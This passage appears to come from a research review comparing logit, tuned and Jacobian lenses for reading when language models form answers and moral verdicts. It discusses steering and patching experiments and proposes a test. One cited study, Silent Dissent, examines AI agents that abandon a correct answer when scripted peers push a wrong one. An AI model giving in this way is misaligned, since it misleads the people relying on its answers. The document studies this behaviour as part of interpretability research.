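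Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found smaller shifts over more prompts. Billa measured how often each lens ranked the right answer first on five tasks, such as sums, capitals and antonyms. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens had zero accuracy up to layer 15, then rose steeply in accuracy between layers 18 and 24. With the tuned lens, the rise came two to five layers earlier. On geography questions, accuracy at layer 22 was 0.26 with the logit lens and 0.70 with the tuned lens.

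Some of the tuned lens's apparent gains at the last layer seem to come from a bug. In a small Qwen model, the logit lens scored 0.002 on geography at that layer and the tuned lens scored 0.576. The paper attributes the gap to a mismatch in normalisation, but the logit lens should match the model's output at the last layer, so an error such as normalising the state twice seems more likely. Such an error would affect only the last layer, not the layers where answers first appear.

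The largest differences between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens come from *Silent Dissent*. In this experiment, an AI agent answers a question such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted peers then insist on a wrong answer, and the agent answers again. Ni and Zou looked for the unspoken middle step, "Spain", in the hidden state from which the second answer begins. Their score is how often the word is among the lens's top 100, minus the same figure for an unrelated entity, averaged over a range of layers. These are the scores for agents that gave in to their peers:

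| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 |

For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers had picked layers where the Jacobian lens did better on a separate set of questions, so part of the difference comes from that choice. Gemma gives a fairer comparison, because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and predicted no difference.

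Even in Gemma, the result depends on the cut-off at 100. When Ni and Zou compared the word's rank directly with the unrelated entity's, the Jacobian lens's advantage disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and turned slightly negative in Gemma. The logit lens also ranked the middle step above the unrelated entity, but mostly outside the top 100. A researcher who used only the top-100 score could conclude that the logit lens had failed to detect the information.

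### Shifts close to zero

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found no shift between the same two lenses in where accuracy peaked. DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, and it could use a row of ten dots before the answer to compute. For each number and for the sum, the researchers looked for the layer and dot at which each lens most often ranked the right value first among all integers. The two lenses gave the same layer and dot in all three cases, and their accuracies there differed by at most two percentage points. But matching peaks don't show that accuracy began to rise at the same layer under both lenses.

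*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens and the tuned lens to test, at each step of a model's written reasoning, whether the hidden state already favoured the correct answer. The two lenses gave the same yes-or-no reading at 99.2% to 100% of steps in four combinations of model and test. However, the researchers fitted the tuned lens on only 30 examples, far too few to estimate a matrix with millions of entries. High agreement is also easy to get if most readings are "no" through either lens.

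Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a separate prompt and lets the model continue from there, disagreed with the logit lens much more often. The two methods agreed on about 75% of steps, and in nearly all the other cases only Patchscopes recovered the answer. Misaligned coordinates can't fully explain the disagreement, because agreement was just as low at the last layer, where the logit lens is exact. The model's computation in the second prompt probably accounts for some of the extra answers.

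*Surrogate Fidelity* found little change when it trained a tuned lens on yes/no reading questions, but this is limited evidence about formation layers. It measured the squared correlation between two models' scores at the same depth, which stays the same if all of one model's scores are doubled. A tuned lens could therefore double every verdict gap at some layer, and so move the layer where the gap reaches half its final size, without affecting the result. The check also used one training run, 100 test prompts and only a few depths.

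In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used readings from the two lenses to predict whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. On three Llama models, prediction accuracy was 0.776 to 0.782 with the logit lens and 0.775 to 0.779 with the tuned lens. The classifier received readings from all layers at once, so the two lenses may provide equally useful information at different depths.

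### What separates large shifts from small ones

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. The shifts are large when researchers measure where a word first passes a threshold, often in the middle layers, and small when they measure where a reading peaks or whether two sets of readings agree overall. The choice of lens also matters less in late layers, where little is left to translate. At layer 62 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, *Silent Dissent* found no clear difference between the lenses, although the Jacobian lens had a large advantage ten layers earlier.

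The effect of changing the lens also depends on the model. In both Qwen models in that study, the middle step became readable many layers earlier with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. In Gemma, it became readable at about the same layer with both lenses, close to the output.

The size of the shift may also depend on the kind of word being read. A model never has to put an intermediate step such as "Spain" into the form it uses for output, but it must eventually do so for its answer. Among Billa's tasks, the logit lens did comparatively well on antonyms, past tenses and analogies, where it began to find answers at layers 17 and 18 of 26, but it took until layer 22 on capitals and other geography questions. A moral verdict is a one-word answer, which suggests a small shift, but the model must also combine several facts about the act to reach it, which leaves more to compute.

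A lens may show what a decision is about without showing which option the model chooses. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that steer an agent through a maze. It uses the Jacobian lens to add up the probabilities of words related to direction, and calls the logarithm of this total *loudness*. Loudness corresponds to T, the total probability of the answer words, and is high across a broad band of middle layers. With the logit lens, loudness is flat across nearly all layers of Qwen3.6-35B.

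At the layer where the Jacobian lens signal was strongest, a linear probe predicted the next move with an accuracy of 0.80 in GPT-OSS-20B and about 0.50 in Qwen, where chance is 0.25. Choosing the move that the lens scored highest gave accuracies of only 0.27 and 0.33. The lens was good at locating the layer but poor at predicting the move. Similarly, in a moral study, an early rise in the probability of "justified" and "wrong" together could show that a verdict is forming, while the difference between the two words' probabilities does not indicate which verdict it will be.

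### From an earlier reading to an earlier verdict

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length overview, concludes from the tuned lens that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. Applied to moral verdicts, the argument would run as follows:

1. At some middle layer, a translated lens shows the verdict gap and the logit lens does not.
2. The gap comes from the hidden states, because the map adds no information of its own.
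3. The model uses what the lens reads to reach its answer.
4. The map is accurate for prompts of this kind.
5. Therefore, the verdict has formed by that layer.

The second premise is true in one sense. A tuned lens applies the same matrix A and constant b to every state at a layer, so two identical states always get identical scores. A gap between two acts must reflect some difference between their states. But the map determines which differences count. Write v for the unembedding vector of "Yes" minus that of "No", and leave out normalisation:

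v · (Ah + b) = (Aᵀv) · h + v · b

The right-hand side is a linear probe with direction Aᵀv. Like any probe, it can exploit a correlation, such as the one between theft and "wrong".

Minimal pairs partly separate the verdict from features that tend to go with it. "Stealing medicine for a dying child" and "stealing medicine from a dying child" both involve theft, so theft's contribution largely cancels out of the gap between their scores. If the two versions also differ in something else that tends to go with the verdict, such as how harsh the wording is, the contribution of that difference stays in the gap.

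An experiment with no moral content supports the second premise but weakens the third. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), models read sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process in which an unseen state sets the odds of the next symbol. The researchers trained a tuned lens only on the models' own outputs and compared its predictions with the true odds. The predictions were best at early to middle layers, where they were close to ideal and slightly better than the models' final output.

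The lens never received the true odds, so the middle layers must contain much information about them. Fitting a map to many noisy outputs can also average out some of the noise, which may make the middle layers look better than they are. But the model's final prediction differed, so a reading can be accurate about the world without matching the model's final answer.

Direct tests of the third premise have given mixed results. *Silent Dissent* took agents that had given in and pushed their hidden states towards the original middle step. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated entity. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. In Gemma the push had no effect, although the middle step was about as readable there as in Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers picked the best strength for the push afterwards, and Gemma might use the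 information in a way that a single push doesn't affect. Still, two models with nearly the same reading responded differently, so the reading alone can't establish that a model uses the middle step.

Studies often leave the fourth premise unchecked. *What do your logits know?* trained its tuned lenses on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and evaluated them on more of the same text. It then used them on yes/no questions about images. A good average score on the Pile is little evidence that the lenses get the ratio of "yes" to "no" right in that setting. Training on the task itself isn't a safe default either, as Deng's task-trained lens showed. A moral study could test the premise directly by checking how well the lens's gap at each layer predicts the final gap on new pairs of acts.

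Even if all four premises hold, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "formed" means. It follows if a verdict has formed once the state contains what later layers will turn into the answer, but not if the model must already rank one word above the other.

### The case for the late reading

The best argument for the logit lens relies on that second meaning. A moral verdict, as measured here, is a preference between words, and the model has no such preference while the difference between its representations of two acts is at right angles to the answer direction. The tuned lens shows a preference at that stage because it approximates work that the later layers have yet to do. On this view, the late rise in the logit-lens curve reflects a real change in the model, which only then brings the difference into line with the answer direction.

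Billa's paper gives this view some experimental support. It introduces the *Linear Accessibility Profile*, which records for each layer how often the logit lens ranks the right answer first, how much better a nonlinear probe does, and how sensitive the output is to small random changes. The logit lens measure predicted where steering works. To steer a model towards "Spanish", for example, Billa took the average hidden state on prompts with that answer, subtracted the average for other prompts, and added the difference while the model processed one of the other prompts.

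In each of five models, the logit lens's best accuracy correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each. A linear probe's accuracy did not show which layer to steer. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at early layers had no effect.

Billa then compared the two lenses as ways to choose a layer for steering. The table gives the layer where each lens was most accurate and, in brackets, the steering effect at that layer as a share of the best effect at any layer.

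| Task (Gemma-2-2B) | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Tuned lens's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The logit lens did better than the tuned lens on four of the five tasks, but for three of those four, the steering directions came from very few prompts with the target answer (3 for analogies, 4 for word transformations and 10 for sequences). Arithmetic and geography had 74 and 56 such prompts, and each lens did better on one of them.

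The high correlations also come partly from the many prompt sets that score zero on both measures, since a set on which the logit lens never finds the answer usually can't be steered either. Among sets where the logit lens reached at least 10% accuracy, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed above 0.8 in three other models.

More importantly, this kind of steering favours the logit lens by design. Adding a vector d to a late state changes a word's score by roughly the dot product of d and that word's unembedding vector, so the steering works when d points towards that vector. As Billa acknowledges, the logit lens measures exactly what the method uses. By contrast, Nadaf's steering towards a task and the removal of framing directions at layer 20 of Gemma-3-4B both had large effects at layers where the logit lens showed little.

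The depth at which the answer direction matters also varies with the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* removed the answer word's direction from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at four depths. On a puzzle about paths through a graph, the removal had the most effect at 86% of the depth, where it changed whether the model was right on 55% of questions. On mathematics problems, it had the most effect at 50% of the depth, where it did so on 40% of questions. These figures are rough, because each test had 20 questions and the intervention was strong enough to make some outputs collapse into repeated fragments, but they don't fit the idea that the answer direction always begins to matter late.

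The logit lens therefore seems to identify correctly when a verdict becomes ready for output, but not when the model starts to depend on it. Billa similarly prefers the logit lens for choosing where to steer and the tuned lens for finding where a concept first emerges. However, one of the paper's arguments for early emergence is weak, because its nonlinear probe had probably learned some of the answers itself. The probe reached 100% on a set of geography questions, while the model answered only 60% of them correctly.

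### The missing experiment

A direct test would apply all three lenses and a probe to the same hidden states. Liga and colleagues' 227 pairs of phrases would be a good starting point because they include non-moral controls. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama, Gemma and Qwen model would cover families in which the readings already differ. A second set of prompts could ask yes/no questions about the same acts. Since Huang found strong biases towards particular words and positions, those questions would have to vary whether "yes" means approval and which answer comes first.

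The tools need comparable training. Researchers would fit one tuned lens on general text and another on moral sentences about different acts, and compute the Jacobian lens separately for each version of a model. They would train the probe to predict the model's final log-ratio rather than human labels. All four tools would then produce a verdict gap in the same units, and researchers would apply the same threshold, half of the final gap, to each. They should also report the total probability of the answer words with every curve.

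Two controls would catch the most likely errors. The first retrains the probe and the tuned lenses after matching each hidden state with the output for a different, randomly chosen prompt. Any gap these versions show on new pairs must come from the procedure. The second control uses the non-moral pairs. If a translated lens moves the formation layer by four layers both for comforting versus mocking a child and for checking versus forgetting a tent, the shift is not specific to morality.

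The decisive part is patching at each layer where one of the tools places the verdict. Suppose the tuned lens reaches half of the gap at layer 14 and the logit lens at layer 21. Copying the whole final-position state at layer 14 from one version of a pair into the other, in both directions, tests whether that state can already move the answer. To test whether the answer depends on what the lens reads, one would copy only the state's component along the lens's direction:

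h′ = h + ((h* − h) · u)u

Here h is the original state, h* is the state from the other version, and u is the lens's direction scaled to length 1. One must first remove any part of u that lies along the answer direction. Otherwise the patch changes the answer directly, and even an irrelevant feature read by the lens will seem to cause it.

The toy model shows why. Its tuned lens reads along (0.8, 1), and the answer direction is (0, 1). Removing the answer direction from the lens direction leaves the direction (1, 0), so the patch changes the impermissible act's state from (−3, 0) to (3, 0). If the later layer uses the first entry of that state, the output score changes from −2.4 to +2.4. If the later layer copies the verdict from another token instead, the score stays at −2.4. With the uncorrected direction, the score would rise in both cases.

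Patches along random directions with similar variance would show how large an effect to expect by chance. The possible results at layer 14 point to different views:

| Result at layer 14 | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The whole state and the lens's direction both move the answer substantially | The model already depends on the verdict information that the tuned lens reads. The logit lens shows only when it becomes ready for output. |
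| The whole state moves the answer, but the lens's direction does not | The state contains information that the model uses, but the tuned lens is probably reading something that merely goes with it. |
| Neither moves the answer | The tuned lens predicts a verdict that reaches the final position later. The logit lens's later layer is closer to the truth. |

If all the tools instead place the verdict within a layer or so of each other, the choice of lens hardly matters for that model. The 80 moral pairs should be enough to test this. If the difference between two lenses' formation layers has a standard deviation of four layers across pairs, the average over 80 pairs has a standard error of about 0.45 layers, so a two-layer shift would be clear, provided the pairs are different enough to count as separate cases.
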